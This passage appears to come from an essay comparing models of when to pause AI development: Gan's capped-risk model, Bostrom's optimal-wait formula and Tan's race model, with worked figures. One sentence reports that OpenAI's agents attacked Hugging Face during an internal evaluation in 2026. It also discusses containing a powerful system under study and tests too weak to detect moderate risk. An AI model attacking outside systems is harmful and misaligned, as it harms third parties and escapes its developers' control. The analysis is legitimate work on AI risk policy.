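| Research on the final model, compared with the first | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
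|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Better models alone don't justify waiting, even if they triple the value of research. Waiting helps noticeably only if early results also go out of date, and even then it lowers the risk by just 3 points. With these numbers, even if Amodei is right that better models make alignment research more productive, pausing early could still be at least as good as pausing late.

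A monthly cap can change the best date. With the assumptions in the last row and a cap of 0.15, about three times looser than the original, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the company pauses earlier, it doesn't learn enough to keep the final models under the cap, and if it pauses later, it has already broken the cap. Under the original cap, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

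### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

For Gan, the harms of delay are lost services and a shrinking lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that does what people want could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it.

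Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if ageing no longer killed them. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. That compares launching now with never launching. If people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk, the best wait in years is:

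best wait = (1/*r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

*p* is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With a 50 percent risk today, it gives:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
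|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Both very slow and very fast safety research favour an early launch. Fast research soon finishes the work, and when research is slow, people die during a wait that adds little safety. A pessimist about alignment research could therefore recommend no wait. Bostrom's launch date depends on the unknown pace of safety research, as does whether Gan's regulator can keep its promises.

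Bostrom's and Gan's models are more alike than the two writers' concerns suggest. The productivity Gan assumes would remove about 64 percent of the remaining risk each year. If we put that rate into Bostrom's formula with a starting risk of 75 percent, the best wait is about 3.4 years, much longer than the one year Gan allows. The comparison is rough, because Bostrom's catastrophe is human extinction and Gan's is an irreversible loss of control.

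Bostrom's result depends heavily on his choice to count only the interests of people who are already alive. Suppose we instead want to maximise the chance that humanity survives, and disasters other than AI carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year. If research removes 10 percent of the risk from AI each year, the best wait rises from about 9 years to about 38. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyse this perspective too but set it aside, and that the best timeline overall depends on other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

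### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research does not progress at a constant rate. Once the system exists, researchers can study it directly instead of only its predecessors, and can use it to help with the work. He therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress as they run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. In some, it is even worth speeding up development to start this productive period sooner.

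Gan usually favours the opposite order. The main reason is that in Bostrom's model AI can cause the catastrophe only when people launch it, so a finished system is safe to study. In Gan's model, a company is in danger the whole time it keeps a powerful model running. Gan's assumption better fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Bostrom's plan would look stronger if developers could reliably contain a system while they study it.

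Bostrom then lets the launch date depend on test results instead of fixing it in advance. In this version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

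Such tests can expose a terrible system but not a moderately bad one. If the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent, two passes in a row leave a 4 percent chance that it is 80 percent. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, five passes still leave a 36 percent chance that it is 20 percent. Both calculations ignore the improvement between tests. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

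He doesn't treat his models as a case for any particular policy, because a badly run pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer uses its lead to pause, since that pause ends once a competitor catches up.

### When a rival may release first

Neither Gan nor Bostrom models a rival who reacts, though the limit on delay in Gan's model stands in for one. Earlier work gives a reason to worry about this omission. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers should accept even more risk. Sharing safety techniques might therefore tempt a selfish developer to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

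In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a December 2025 preprint since revised, Tan (2026) argues that competition can make a developer release a system that it expects to do more harm than good. In an example with invented numbers, two companies can each release a system that has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each company would lose 1,000 in a disaster, whichever one caused it. If there is no disaster, the first to release wins 100 and the other gets nothing. Releasing costs 10.

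A company that goes first can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 − 10, which is −240. If it waits and its rival releases, it can expect −300. So it releases, although both companies would be better off if neither did. If the disaster were ten times worse, the expected values would be −2,940 and −3,000, and going first would still be better by 60, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same in both cases and cancels out. Tan calls the conditions under which companies release at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

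The cancellation depends on the rival releasing whatever the company does. If waiting gave a 20 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, the company in the example would do equally well by waiting or releasing. If the disaster were ten times worse, a 2 percent chance would be enough. A larger disaster therefore encourages restraint if each side has some influence over the other. Tan acknowledges earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

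Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. That may be true of a system that gives its owner decisive military power, but it doesn't describe today's market, where several companies sell comparable models and some have delayed releases on their own. He suggests deliberately making the assumption less true by having the winner share the prize. If the winner in the example got 55 and the other company 45, a company would gain only 0.7 × 10 = 7 by going first, less than the cost of releasing.

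Tan's other remedy is to make developers liable for the damage they cause, up to the total loss to both sides. He admits that nobody could collect after an extinction, but he thinks liability could still deter an unsafe release, because a developer can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

Competition also shortens how long Gan's company can delay. With the original cap and a lead of six months instead of 12, the company has 24 months in all, and safety research has to be at least 0.72 times as productive as assumed. With a rival right behind it, the company has only 18 months, and the required productivity rises to 0.96 times the assumed level. It would then need to use nearly all of its compute for safety throughout, leaving almost none to build the model.
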